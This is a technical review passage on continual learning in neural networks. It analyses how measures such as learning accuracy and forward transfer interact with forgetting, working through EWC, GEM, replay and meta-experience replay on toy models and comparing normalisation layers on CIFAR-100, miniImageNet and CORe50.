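Two networks can have the same LA even if one of them learned most of the task from the first few batches. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018), which introduced a cheaper version of GEM, also proposed the learning curve area (LCA) to capture this difference. Let Z(b) be the accuracy on a task after b batches of its data, averaged over all tasks. *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* (2019) writes the score as

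LCA(β) = [Z(0) + Z(1) + … + Z(β)] / (β + 1)

The number of batches β should be small, because the aim is to find models that learn from few examples. The A-GEM paper equates LCA(0) with Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's forward transfer, but LCA(0) subtracts no baseline and includes the first task. The invented learner would contribute 20% to LCA(0) and nothing to zero-shot transfer.

Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, object that LCA measures average accuracy, not how fast a network adapts. A network that scores 50% before training and after each of the first two batches has an LCA(2) of 50%. So does one that climbs from 20% to 50% to 80%. Inamdar and colleagues propose "per-shot plasticity", which measures how much the network improves as it receives more examples. In their image-classification experiments, LA was nearly the same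 for most methods, but accuracy on future tasks after adapting to ten examples differed clearly. LA is less likely to hide such differences in a single pass, where networks usually stop well short of their best accuracy.

Forward transfer can also be measured by how much training a network needs to reach a fixed accuracy. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) divides the number of passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on the first task by the number needed on the second. A ratio of 1 means no transfer, and a larger ratio means the network learned the second task faster. Because the ratio compares two different tasks, it would also rise if the second task were easier.

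### A classifier on frozen features

All the measurements that use accuracy after training depend on how the continual learner trains. EWC's penalty, for instance, also restricts the network while it learns the new task. Chen and colleagues argue that forward transfer should measure how easy the new task is to learn from the features that earlier training produced, independent of such restrictions.

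They stop after task j, copy the network and freeze its feature layers. Then they take k labelled examples of each class in the next task, with k between 5 and 100 in most of their experiments, and fit a temporary linear classifier to the features. If P(j,k) is that classifier's accuracy on the next task's test set, their score is

Few-example transfer = [P(1,k) + … + P(T−1,k)] / (T − 1)

They then discard the classifier and train the continual learner on the full task as usual. The temporary classifier avoids the problem of the untrained output layer because it learns which features go with which class.

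The score subtracts no baseline, so the hypothetical learner would get 50%, even though untrained features alone would give 35%. When all methods use the same kind of network and the same examples, the missing baseline doesn't affect their ranking, but the score doesn't measure how much the earlier tasks contributed. For a network pretrained on a large dataset, the appropriate baseline would be the pretrained features, which may already make the new task easy.

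Chen and colleagues accept that learning accuracy (LA) is useful for judging a complete learner on a fixed benchmark. They prefer their own measure for a model that others will later adapt to tasks not known in advance, because those users need not keep the learner's restrictions on training. In a stream, however, the learner has to train under those restrictions, so a network with a heavy penalty on weight changes could have excellent features for the next task and still learn it poorly.

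## Why protecting old tasks can slow new learning

Most methods for reducing forgetting change or block some of the weight updates that training on the new task would otherwise make. How much this hinders learning the new task depends on whether the network can learn it through different weight changes, and whether a single pass over the data provides enough updates to do so.

### Transfer and interference

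The gradient of the loss on an example has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. When the network takes a small step against the gradient of example i, with learning rate η, the loss on another example j changes too:

change in loss on j ≈ −η × g(i)·g(j)

Here g(i) and g(j) are the two gradients, and the dot product g(i)·g(j) multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. Riemer and colleagues call it transfer when the dot product is positive, since learning i then lowers the loss on j, and interference when it is negative. With gradients (2, 1) and (1, −1), the dot product is 2 − 1 = 1. The change to the second weight raises the loss on j, but the change to the first lowers it by more.

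The dot product of two examples' gradients is the same in either order, so if a step on a 3 damages the network's performance on a 0, a step on that 0 would at that moment damage its performance on the 3. A weight that matters to only one of the two examples contributes nothing to the dot product, because the other example's gradient is zero there. Separating the weights that different tasks use therefore reduces interference, but it also reduces the possible transfer. Riemer and colleagues criticise earlier methods for limiting damage to old tasks by limiting shared weights, which may leave future tasks less to build on.

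### One weight, two tasks

A toy model with a single weight w illustrates what a penalty does. Its loss is w²/2 on the old task and (w − 2)²/2 on the new task. Both losses have a curvature (second derivative) of 1, and their minima are at w = 0 and w = 2. Training on the old task has left w at 0. Between 0 and 2, the two gradients, w and w − 2, have opposite signs, so every step that helps the new task harms the old one.

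Now add a penalty of (λ/2)w² for moving away from the old optimum. Training on the new task until nothing changes any more gives w = 2/(1 + λ):

| Penalty weight λ | Final w | Loss added to old task | Loss left on new task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.25 |

Raising λ from 1 to 3 removes three-quarters of the remaining forgetting but increases the total loss. No training method could do much better with this model on these tasks, because getting both losses below 0.5 would require w to be both below 1 and above 1.

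If the optima are a distance d apart, the loss added to the old task is (d²/2)/(1 + λ)² and the loss left on the new one is (d²/2)λ²/(1 + λ)². When the optima coincide, both losses are zero whatever the penalty, so protecting the old task does not hinder the new one but is also unnecessary.

A heavy penalty can also slow training by requiring a smaller learning rate. Gradient descent on the penalised loss diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2/(1 + λ), which is 2 without a penalty but 0.5 with λ = 3. Plain gradient descent usually uses one learning rate for the whole network, so a heavy penalty on a few weights can force smaller steps on all the others. In offline training, a researcher can make up for this with more passes over the data.

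### Elastic weight consolidation

Real networks have many weights, and an old task does not depend on all of them equally. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, argue that a network with more weights than it needs has many settings that perform equally well, so some solution to the new task probably lies close to the old one. EWC searches for it by minimising

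new-task loss + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of F(i) × [w(i) − w\*(i)]²

where w\*(i) is the value of weight i after the old task and F(i) is its importance. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for important weights. F(i) comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities respond to a small change in each weight. Near a minimum it equals the curvature of the old loss. In the one-weight model that curvature is 1, so with λ = 1 the penalty is the old loss itself, which is why λ = 1 gave the lowest total.

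EWC can also be understood in Bayesian terms. It summarises what the old data imply about the weights as a bell curve centred on w\*, then uses this as the starting belief for the new task. To limit computation, it treats the weights as independent.

Adding a second weight shows how penalizing some weights more than others can help. Let the old loss be u²/2, which doesn't depend on the weight v, and let the new loss be (u + v − 2)²/2. Both weights start at 0. Training on the new task alone moves them to u = v = 1 and raises the old loss by 0.5. A penalty of weight 3 on both stops them at 0.4, which raises the old loss by only 0.08 but leaves a new loss of 0.72. EWC with the same λ puts the whole penalty on u, and training ends at u = 0 and v = 2, where both losses are zero. The tasks therefore don't conflict, and the equal penalty created a trade-off by restricting v, which the old task doesn't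 use.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained a network offline on three permuted-digit tasks. An equal penalty on all weights reduced forgetting of the first task, but the network could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned the new tasks and retained the old ones. The researchers also compared which weights were important to each of two tasks. When the tasks differed only in a small square of shuffled pixels, the network used much the same weights for both in all layers. When nearly all the pixels were shuffled, it used largely separate weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output.

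This division can use up the spare weights, since every task adds constraints and none are removed. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) raises the related objection that, although spare capacity shows that a network can learn now, a method that keeps adding protection also needs a way to relax obsolete constraints.

Some of the slowdown that EWC appears to cause comes from its implementation. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not describe in detail how to compute F, and van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of doing so offline. On the digit pairs, with the task given, all five reached about 99% at their best λ, against 85% for sequential training. But one common version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation. That version adds up the gradients in a batch before squaring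 them, so positive and negative entries can cancel and make a weight look unimportant. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best accuracies ranged from 83.3% to 84.9%, and the exact calculation scored highest. A λ copied from another paper may therefore be far too large, and the resulting poor learning would look like a conflict between tasks.

### Projection in GEM

GEM puts no spring on the weights. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato require that the loss on each old task's stored examples never exceed what it was when the previous task ended, and they enforce this at every update:

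1. Compute the gradient g on the new examples, and a gradient g(k) on the stored examples of each old task k.
2. Take every dot product g·g(k). If none is negative, a small step should not raise any old loss, and the network uses g unchanged.
3. If any is negative, find the vector closest to g whose dot product with every g(k) is zero or more.
4. Update the weights with that vector instead of g.

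In step 3, the program only has to find one number per old task, because the answer always has the form g + v(1)g(1) + v(2)g(2) + …, with no v(k) negative. With 20 tasks that is at most 19 numbers, compared with 1,109,240 weights in the CIFAR-100 network. Computing the old gradients at every update takes most of the time.

With one old task, whose gradient is h, the corrected vector is

g − [(g·h)/(h·h)] × h

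which is g with its component along h removed. To first order, an update with g lowers the new loss by η times the squared length of g. The corrected update lowers it by only sin²φ of that amount, where φ is the angle between g and h. At 90 degrees nothing is lost. At 120 degrees the network keeps 75% of its progress, at 135 degrees half, and at 180 degrees none. Further old tasks can only lower the figure.

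In the one-weight model the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. GEM would allow the first step, because the old gradient is zero at the old optimum, and then block every step after it. In the two-weight model the angle after the first step is 135 degrees. The projection removes the change to u and leaves v free, so training reaches a solution to the new task but closes the gap half as fast. Ten updates at a learning rate of 0.1 are not enough for it:

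| Two-weight model | Old loss, 10 updates | New loss, 10 updates | Old loss, end | New loss, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Equal penalty, λ = 3 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| EWC, λ = 3 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| GEM | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

EWC and GEM eventually find a good solution to the two tasks, but after ten updates their loss on the new task is still about eight times that of the unprotected model. In a single pass, protection can therefore lower LA even when the tasks are fully compatible.

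In the EWC run, the penalty has zero gradient while the weights are at their old values, so u rises to 0.36 over the first four updates before drifting back towards 0. Larger networks show a similar pattern, which *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* describes as the "stability gap". Accuracy on earlier tasks drops sharply when training on a new one begins, then partly recovers.

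Shah, Arya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* that GEM's projection can cut plasticity substantially when tasks are diverse, because it discards every conflicting component of the update. GEM's high LA in the earlier digit experiments doesn't refute this, because its learning rate was also much higher. Their alternative, COLD, sums the gradients, with a fixed weight V on the new task and a changing weight on each old one. An old task's weight grows while its loss on stored examples exceeds a reference level by more than a set tolerance, and shrinks otherwise. This allows an old task's loss to rise briefly, but the longer it stays above that limit, the more strongly COLD counters the rise.

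In their theorems, a larger V tightens the guarantee on the new task in proportion to 1/V and loosens the guarantee on the old ones in proportion to V. These are upper limits on how badly COLD can do, so the trade-off is in its guarantees, and another method might do better on both the new task and the old ones. Shah and colleagues also take a negative alignment between the tasks' gradients as a sign that forgetting is unavoidable, but their measure uses the worst dot product over all permitted weights, including weights that training may never reach. In the two-weight model, that worst value is negative (the dot product is −1 at u = 1 and v = 0, for instance), yet u = 0 and v = 2 solves both tasks.

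### Replay, distillation and frozen layers

When a share α of each training batch consists of old examples, the update follows (1 − α) times the new task's gradient plus α times the old task's gradient. If the two gradients are at right angles, filling half the batch with old examples halves the first-order progress on the new task. If they are identical, replay does not reduce that progress. In the one-weight model, a share α leads to the same end point as a penalty of weight λ = α/(1 − α), so a share of one half corresponds to λ = 1 and a share of three-quarters to λ = 3.

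This assumes that old examples replace new ones. A method can instead add them to a full batch of new examples, which requires more computation. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) did this with language models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters, which made one pass through 100 billion tokens (word pieces) each of English, French and German. Replay made up 0%, 25% or 50% of each batch, and a 50% share doubled the computation per new token. At a given model size, more replay lowered both the average loss at the end and the average loss on each language just after training on it. The second measure is the counterpart of LA.

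Replay did not slow new learning in these runs, although the extra training that came with it may explain part of the gain. Raising the replay share to 25% was a better use of computation than enlarging the model, but raising it further to 50% was not. However, Mahdaviyeh and colleagues proved in 2025 that replay can increase forgetting in some linear models.

Distillation restricts a network's outputs by training it to reproduce those of a saved copy of the old network. One early version, Learning without Forgetting, does this on the new task's images, so it needs no stored examples. The weights can change freely as long as the old outputs stay the same, which makes distillation less rigid than penalizing changes to all weights equally. But the layers that produce those outputs also serve the new task, and distillation penalizes any change to them that would alter the old outputs, even if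 it would improve them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rejected distillation for GEM because holding old predictions constant rules out positive backward transfer.

Freezing layers is a blunter method because it blocks changes to those layers even when the changes would not harm old tasks. It sets their part of the gradient to zero, which reduces each step's first-order progress to the trainable weights' share of the squared gradient length. If the frozen layers account for 80% of the squared length, each step makes a fifth of the first-order progress it would make without freezing.

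How much to freeze is the subject of a study by He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*. In a linear model they prove that training only a small part of the weights forgets less than training all of them when the tasks' solutions are close together. They then built an adaptive method that compares the new task's gradient with the previous task's, and trains more of the network when the two point in different directions. On CIFAR-100 they report:

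| Split CIFAR-100 | LA (%) | ACC (%) | Reported forgetting (points) | LA − ACC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 60.7 | 42.3 | 24.8 | 18.5 |
| Most weights frozen | 57.4 | 43.4 | 24.0 | 14.0 |
| Adaptive | 67.3 | 47.2 | 24.2 | 20.1 |

The forgetting scores are almost equal across the methods, but they are inconsistent with the LA and ACC columns. He and colleagues measure forgetting from the score just after learning, so LA − ACC should be the same fraction of forgetting, (T − 1)/T, in every row. Instead, the fraction ranges from 0.58 to 0.83. If LA and ACC are right, freezing reduced later losses but lowered LA by 3.3 points. The adaptive method lost slightly more points than full training, though about the same share of what it had learned (30%), and its final accuracy was 4.9 points higher.

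The slow learning under a fixed freeze was partly avoidable, but forgetting remained. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, the adaptive method's advantage over full training shrank to 1.5 points in LA and 1.3 in ACC.

### Aligning gradients with Meta-Experience Replay

Instead of restricting updates that interfere, Riemer and colleagues tried to make interference rarer. For two examples i and j, their ideal objective is to minimise

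loss(i) + loss(j) − α × g(i)·g(j)

where α now sets how much alignment counts. The last term rewards weights at which the two gradients agree. It could do so by having examples share weights where their gradients agree and use separate weights where they don't.

Minimising this directly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Meta-Experience Replay (MER) approximates it with Reptile, an algorithm from meta-learning (research on training networks so that they learn well later). For each new example, MER draws several small batches from its memory and adds the new example to each. It trains on one example at a time, and after each batch it can move the weights part of the way back to where they were before that batch. After the whole set of batches, it can also move the weights part of the way back to where they were before the set.

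This favours alignment because the second step in a batch uses a gradient computed after the first step has changed the weights. Averaged over both possible orders, this change pushes the weights towards values where the dot product of the two gradients is larger. The push grows with the square of the learning rate, while the rest of the movement grows in proportion to the learning rate. Taking large steps and then keeping a fraction of the total movement therefore gives alignment more influence than taking small steps throughout.

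To check that this happened, Riemer and colleagues kept a separate record of all past examples. As each new example arrived, they took the dot product of its gradient with those of five past examples drawn at random. The averages over training were:

| Mean dot product | Permuted digits | Rotated digits | 100 permuted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | −0.569 | −1.652 | −1.280 |
| MER | +0.042 | +0.017 | +0.131 |

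On all three streams, the average changed from interference to very slight transfer. The sizes of these averages are harder to interpret than their signs, because a dot product depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. For example, rotated digits resemble one another more than permuted digits do, yet they had the most negative mean under ordinary replay. Still, MER had the highest LA of the methods compared earlier on both 20-task digit streams, so its gains did not come from learning new tasks less well.

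The language-model study repeated the idea with a much lighter version, which after every 500 batches kept only a tenth of the change in the weights. This added almost no computation and improved the loss both just after learning and at the end. Combining 50% replay with Reptile gave the least forgetting at every model size. On three benchmarks of general ability, the 560-million-parameter model averaged 67.5 with 25% replay and Reptile, 66.4 with replay alone and 65.4 with Reptile alone. The 1-billion-parameter model gained little on average from combining them.

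These results are good evidence that some of the conflict under ordinary training can be removed. But alignment has limits. In the one-weight model, the gradients have opposite signs everywhere between the optima, and no training procedure can change that.

### The trade-off in plain sequential training

A wider network should suffer less from the conflict if spare weights make compatible solutions more likely. *The Importance of Being Lazy* found in 2025 that whether width helps depends on how much the network's features change during training. The two extremes are lazy training, where the features hardly change, and rich training, where the network keeps learning new features however wide it is. A setting between 0 and 1 moves the network from lazy to rich.

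When the network trained on all of CIFAR-10 at once, more feature learning and more width both lowered its error. When the classes were split into successive tasks, raising the feature-learning setting from zero at first improved learning accuracy with little extra forgetting. Beyond a certain point, forgetting rose steeply and learning accuracy improved only slightly. Networks of every width reached their best final accuracy at a setting of about 0.1, and above that, extra width did not help. The study concludes that neither scale nor feature learning avoids the trade-off between learning accuracy and forgetting.

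That conclusion applies to plain sequential training, and the study leaves replay and EWC to future work. The trade-off weakened as tasks became more alike. When fewer pixels changed between permuted-digit tasks, the best setting moved towards 1. When each task had many classes of photographs, feature learning beyond a threshold even reduced forgetting, probably because the features from the first task already suited later tasks.

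In the one-weight model, the distance between the tasks' optima set the size of the losses. This distance also appears in a theory of one-pass training without replay. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) measure forgetting by how much the squared distance between the weights and an old task's optimum grows after the task is learned. For convex losses, which are bowl-shaped like the quadratics above, they prove upper limits on expected forgetting. The distance between any two tasks' optima has a coefficient in these limits that is never negative, so moving optima apart can't lower the limits.

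The upper limits are not exact. In the one-weight model without a penalty, the squared distance from the old optimum grows from 0 to 4, while the upper limit after long noise-free training is 8. Cao and colleagues prove no matching lower limits, so they do not show that any forgetting is unavoidable.

Their experiments with ordinary neural networks show where the cost of dissimilar tasks falls when nothing protects the old ones. In a stream of six permuted-digit tasks, they varied how far the last task's pixels differed from the first task's. The identity between the scores gives LA from their ACC and BWT:

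| Pixels reshuffled relative to the first task | ACC (%) | BWT (points) | LA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.1 | +0.6 | 74.6 |
| 40% | 71.0 | −4.5 | 74.8 |
| 100% | 70.2 | −5.5 | 74.8 |

Learning accuracy (LA) hardly changed, so the loss in accuracy was entirely on the old tasks. On CIFAR-100, LA was also steady, at 36.3% to 36.6%. Protecting the old tasks would shift some of this loss to the new task unless training could find weights that suit both.

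New learning can also slow down without any protection of old tasks. When Cao and colleagues raised the number of training examples per permuted-digit task from 1,500 to 2,500, learning accuracy (LA) rose from 70.0% to 74.8%, but with 5,000 examples it fell to 70.9%. LA also rose and then fell on CIFAR-100. One possible cause is loss of plasticity, in which earlier training leaves a network less able to learn. This could also cause low LA under EWC or GEM, so a fair test of protection has to compare the protected network with an unprotected one that has had the same training.

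## Normalisation layers as a test case

A network's design can shift the balance between learning and forgetting even when nothing in it protects old tasks. *Continual Normalization* (Pham, Liu and Hoi, 2022) kept the stream and replay method fixed and changed only the normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through a network. On CIFAR-100, adding batch normalisation doubled forgetting but raised learning accuracy (LA) enough that final accuracy still rose by nine points.

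### Batch normalisation and its running averages

Most of these experiments use ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers. Its layers turn an image into a stack of channels, each a grid of values for how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Batch normalisation puts every channel on a common scale. During training, it computes the mean μ and variance σ² of each channel over all positions in all images of the current batch, and replaces each value a with

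γ × (a − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β by gradient descent, like its other weights.

At test time, the network may have to classify a single image, so it can't rely on a batch. It uses running averages from training instead. After each training batch, the running mean moves a fraction η of the way towards that batch's mean, and the running variance moves in the same way:

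running mean ← running mean + η × (batch mean − running mean)

The usual value of η is 0.1, which gives the latest 22 batches about 90% of the weight. This does no harm if every batch comes from the same distribution, but a CIFAR-100 task of 2,500 images lasts for 250 batches of ten. Without replay, all the earlier tasks together have a weight of 0.9²⁵⁰, or about four trillionths, by the end of that task. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Overcoming Recency Bias of Normalization Statistics in Continual Learning* that, in general, a task's weight falls exponentially with the number of tasks since. Replay helps by putting old images into the batches, but T tasks have equal weight only if the current one supplies about 1/T of each batch. If the seventeenth task fills half of each batch and the sixteen earlier tasks share the other half, the new task has about sixteen times the weight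 of any old one.

Suppose a channel averages 2 on images from the first task and 6 on images from the latest, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. While the network was training on the first task, normalisation shifted that task's values to an average of 0. Once the running mean has moved to 6, normalisation shifts them to an average of −4. The later layers never trained on such inputs and may misclassify the first task's images, even if no weight has changed. Pham and colleagues call this the cross-task normalisation effect.

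### Group normalisation and Continual Normalisation

Group normalisation divides a layer's channels into groups and computes each group's mean and variance from a single image. The calculation is the same in training and testing, so it needs no running averages. Group normalisation becomes layer normalisation when all channels are in one group, and instance normalisation when each channel has its own group.

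Pham and colleagues' Continual Normalisation applies group normalisation without a learned scale and shift, then batch normalisation with them. The first step reduces differences between tasks before they reach the running averages. The second keeps the training benefits of batch normalisation but also its running averages, so some drift can remain.

### Results on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet

From the usual 20-task split of CIFAR-100, Pham and colleagues used three tasks to choose settings and the other 17 for the scores. A ResNet-18 with random initial weights made one pass through the stream in batches of ten, with a replay memory of 50 images per task. Testing was task-incremental, and the figures are averages over five runs:

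| Normalisation | LA (%) | FM (points) | ACC (%) | ACC − LA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.26 | 4.46 | 55.87 | −1.39 |
| Group | 68.03 | 7.39 | 63.42 | −4.61 |
| Batch | 71.56 | 9.24 | 64.97 | −6.59 |
| Continual | 74.27 | 7.29 | 67.48 | −6.79 |

The network without normalisation forgot least but had the lowest final accuracy, because it had learned each task much less well. The networks with group and batch normalisation differed less. The one with group normalisation forgot 1.9 points less, but its LA was 3.5 points lower and its final accuracy was 1.6 points lower. The difference in LA is much larger than the variation between runs. The difference in forgetting is less certain, since the standard deviations of FM were 1.2 and 2.0 points.

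Pham and colleagues credit Continual Normalisation with both better learning and less forgetting than batch normalisation. Its FM is indeed lower, but the last column shows that the network with Continual Normalisation lost slightly more accuracy after learning each task than the one with batch normalisation. Its 2.5-point lead in final accuracy therefore came entirely from LA. FM is higher for batch normalisation because accuracy on old tasks tended to peak some time after the network had learned them.

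The results on miniImageNet, another set of photographs in 100 classes, show even less of a trade-off. Batch normalisation had an LA of 65.24%, against 59.25% for group normalisation, and its final accuracy was 3.4 points higher. Their FM scores were 8.57 and 8.31, a gap far smaller than the variation between runs, so batch normalisation learned better without measurably more forgetting.

The trade-off was clearest with DER++, a form of replay that also trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs for the stored images. On CIFAR-100, group normalisation had an FM of 5.70 and an LA of 69.63%, compared with 8.58 and 73.78% for batch normalisation. Batch normalisation's higher learning accuracy almost exactly offset its greater forgetting, and both networks finished at about 66.5%. The published DER++ row for no normalisation can't be used for comparison because its FM and LA, including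 their standard deviations, are identical to those for ordinary replay, which suggests a copying error.

Instance normalisation does not fit easily with the explanation based on running averages. It uses no running averages, yet with ordinary replay it led to more forgetting than any other layer, at 11.47 points on CIFAR-100 and 15.28 on miniImageNet. Pham and colleagues attribute its poor results to the fact that it was not designed for image recognition. Whatever the cause, removing the running averages does not guarantee low forgetting.

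### How much forgetting the running averages cause

To isolate the drift, Pham and colleagues trained a small network on five permuted-digit tasks, with batch normalisation after each of its two hidden layers. Before testing, they replaced the running averages with averages computed from the training data of all the tasks. A learner in a real stream couldn't make this replacement, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any change in accuracy must come from the averages.

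| Permuted digits | LA (%) | FM (points) | ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training, running averages | 87.74 | 18.65 | 72.81 |
| Sequential training, recomputed averages | 88.24 | 15.13 | 75.92 |
| Replay, running averages | 88.23 | 9.34 | 80.66 |
| Replay, recomputed averages | 88.46 | 8.51 | 81.75 |

Better averages reduced forgetting and left LA almost unchanged, so this part of the forgetting was not necessary for learning new tasks. It was fairly small, about a fifth of the total without replay and a tenth with it. The test may understate the full effect of batch normalisation, though, because the weights had still been trained on batches dominated by the current task.

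The averages mattered even less on photographs. Pham and colleagues repeated the test with replay on four CIFAR-100 tasks, the most that would fit in their graphics card's memory. Recomputing the averages lowered FM only from 6.21 to 5.87, while group normalisation had an FM of 2.23, so most of the gap between the two layers must have another cause. One possible cause is that group normalisation had less accuracy to lose, since its LA was 53.25%, compared with 63.98% for batch normalisation.

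Cha, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Balanced Batch Normalization for Exemplar-based Class-Incremental Learning*, found that better averages can even lower accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 offline on ten tasks from ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with 2,000 stored images and class-incremental testing. When they froze the trained network and recomputed its averages from all the data, accuracy fell slightly, which they attribute to a mismatch with the old scale and shift. When they also retrained the scale and shift on all the data, accuracy rose considerably, although these make up less than 1% of the network's weights. But the retraining also let the network learn from old images again, so the gain doesn't measure how much the biased scale and shift had reduced accuracy.

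### Learning accuracy and transfer

Pham and colleagues interpret the higher LA of batch normalisation as better transfer of knowledge between tasks, for two reasons. Batch normalisation makes the loss easier to minimise, and during replay it normalises new images with statistics computed partly from old ones. The first reason would also apply to a network that learned only one task, so it isn't evidence of transfer.

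A fair test needs a single-task baseline for each kind of layer. If batch normalisation also led by 3.5 points in the single-task baselines, its lead in the stream would not be evidence about the effect of earlier tasks. Pham and colleagues report no such baseline in the main text or the appendix.

Their appendix does include an experiment that bears on the second reason. Without replay, batches contain no old images, so if mixed batches explained the lead of batch normalisation, that lead should shrink. It grew:

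| Without replay | LA (%) | FM (points) | ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, group | 52.62 | 17.40 | 36.66 |
| CIFAR-100, batch | 65.74 | 33.93 | 33.47 |
| miniImageNet, group | 39.60 | 12.97 | 28.05 |
| miniImageNet, batch | 57.20 | 29.76 | 32.26 |

Without replay, the lead in LA over group normalisation was 13.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 17.6 on miniImageNet, compared with 3.5 and 6.0 with replay. Mixed batches are therefore unlikely to be the main source of the lead. A simpler explanation is that group normalisation learns more slowly in a single pass, and the extra training from replay lets it catch up. Without replay, both layers forgot much more, and on CIFAR-100 the layer that forgot less finished ahead.

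LA can also change when the network has learned exactly the same things. Pham and colleagues varied η for networks trained on CIFAR-100 with replay and batch normalisation. During training, batch normalisation uses each batch's own mean and variance, so η affects only the averages used in testing.

| η | LA (%) | FM (points) | ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64.81 | 6.32 | 62.90 |
| 0.05 | 68.43 | 7.18 | 63.61 |
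| 0.1 | 71.56 | 9.24 | 64.97 |
| 0.5 | 68.86 | 8.54 | 62.43 |
| 0.9 | 66.81 | 9.03 | 61.46 |

LA and forgetting both rise as η increases from 0.01 to 0.1. A low η keeps old statistics in the averages for longer, which suits old tasks better than the one just learned. A more plastic and less stable network would show the same pattern, but η doesn't alter the training of the weights. The 6.8-point range in LA is almost twice the lead that Pham and colleagues attribute to transfer.

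Giving the statistics of every batch since the start equal weight removes the bias towards the current task, but it lowered LA to 45.53% and final accuracy to 35.86%. Many of those statistics came from early versions of the network and no longer matched its weights.

### Eight layers compared

*New Insights for the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a layer that applies batch normalisation to half of the channels and a learned mixture of instance and layer normalisation to the other half. The split is meant to let one half favour plasticity and the other stability. Continual Normalisation instead applies its two steps in sequence to the same channels.

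They compared it with seven other layers on miniImageNet and on CORe50, a dataset of 50 objects split into ten tasks. Both comparisons used DER++ with 50 stored images per task. Switchable normalisation learns a mixture of batch, instance and layer statistics. Representative batch normalisation adds a per-image correction to ordinary batch normalisation.

| Normalisation | miniImageNet: LA | FM | ACC | CORe50: LA | FM | ACC |
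|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 53.6 | 3.9 | 54.8 | 47.2 | 6.3 | 44.9 |
| Instance | 58.5 | 9.7 | 52.9 | 40.8 | 3.3 | 42.0 |
| Group | 59.6 | 4.3 | 59.9 | 46.3 | 7.9 | 42.3 |
| Batch | 63.8 | 7.7 | 58.9 | 49.0 | 7.2 | 45.6 |
| Switchable | 66.8 | 8.0 | 62.4 | 58.9 | 8.6 | 52.4 |
| Representative batch | 67.5 | 7.4 | 62.2 | 55.7 | 8.9 | 49.6 |
| Continual | 70.8 | 9.0 | 63.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | 48.6 |
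| Split | 72.2 | 9.3 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 9.0 | 55.0 |

On miniImageNet, layer normalisation produced the least forgetting. The split layer produced more than twice as much, but its final accuracy was ten points higher because its learning accuracy was 18.6 points higher and the extra forgetting offset only 8.6 of those points. The split layer's lead over Continual Normalisation is much less certain, because it is 1.3 points and Continual Normalisation's final accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.0.

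On CORe50, the eight layers rank in the same order by LA and by final accuracy, and the split layer has both the highest final accuracy and the highest forgetting. Selecting the layer with the lowest FM would have picked instance normalisation, which has the lowest final accuracy. Some agreement between LA and final accuracy is inevitable, but the layers also differed much more in LA than in forgetting.

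No layer had consistently low forgetting. Instance normalisation forgot least on CORe50 and most on miniImageNet. When Jung and colleagues repeated the CORe50 comparison with ordinary replay, layer normalisation forgot 9.1 points, slightly more than batch normalisation at 8.8. The split layer again had the highest final accuracy.

### Later tests

Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison on all 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, again with DER++, one pass and batches of ten, but with 2,000 stored images. Batch normalisation finished at 65.5%, close to Pham and colleagues' figure, while group normalisation reached only 43.5%. Group normalisation didn't forget less either. Its FM was 2.3, against 1.3 for batch normalisation, and results varied widely between the three runs. Even if every task had returned to its best past accuracy, the network with group normalisation would have averaged only about 46%,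 so the problem was poor learning. Lyu and colleagues used the same learning rate for every layer on CIFAR-100, which may not have suited group normalisation.

The advantage of Continual Normalisation over batch normalisation also shrank. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.7 points with DER++ and disappeared with another replay method. It was still 3.4 points with DER++ on miniImageNet.

Lyu and colleagues' version of batch normalisation learns how much weight to give each task during training. For testing, it uses running averages that lie between the usual kind and an equal weighting of all batches. With DER++ and 2,000 stored images, it reached 70.3% on CIFAR-100, 4.8 points above ordinary batch normalisation. With ordinary batch normalisation, restoring every old task to its best past accuracy would have added only 1.2 points, so most of the improvement must have come from learning the tasks to a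 higher accuracy.

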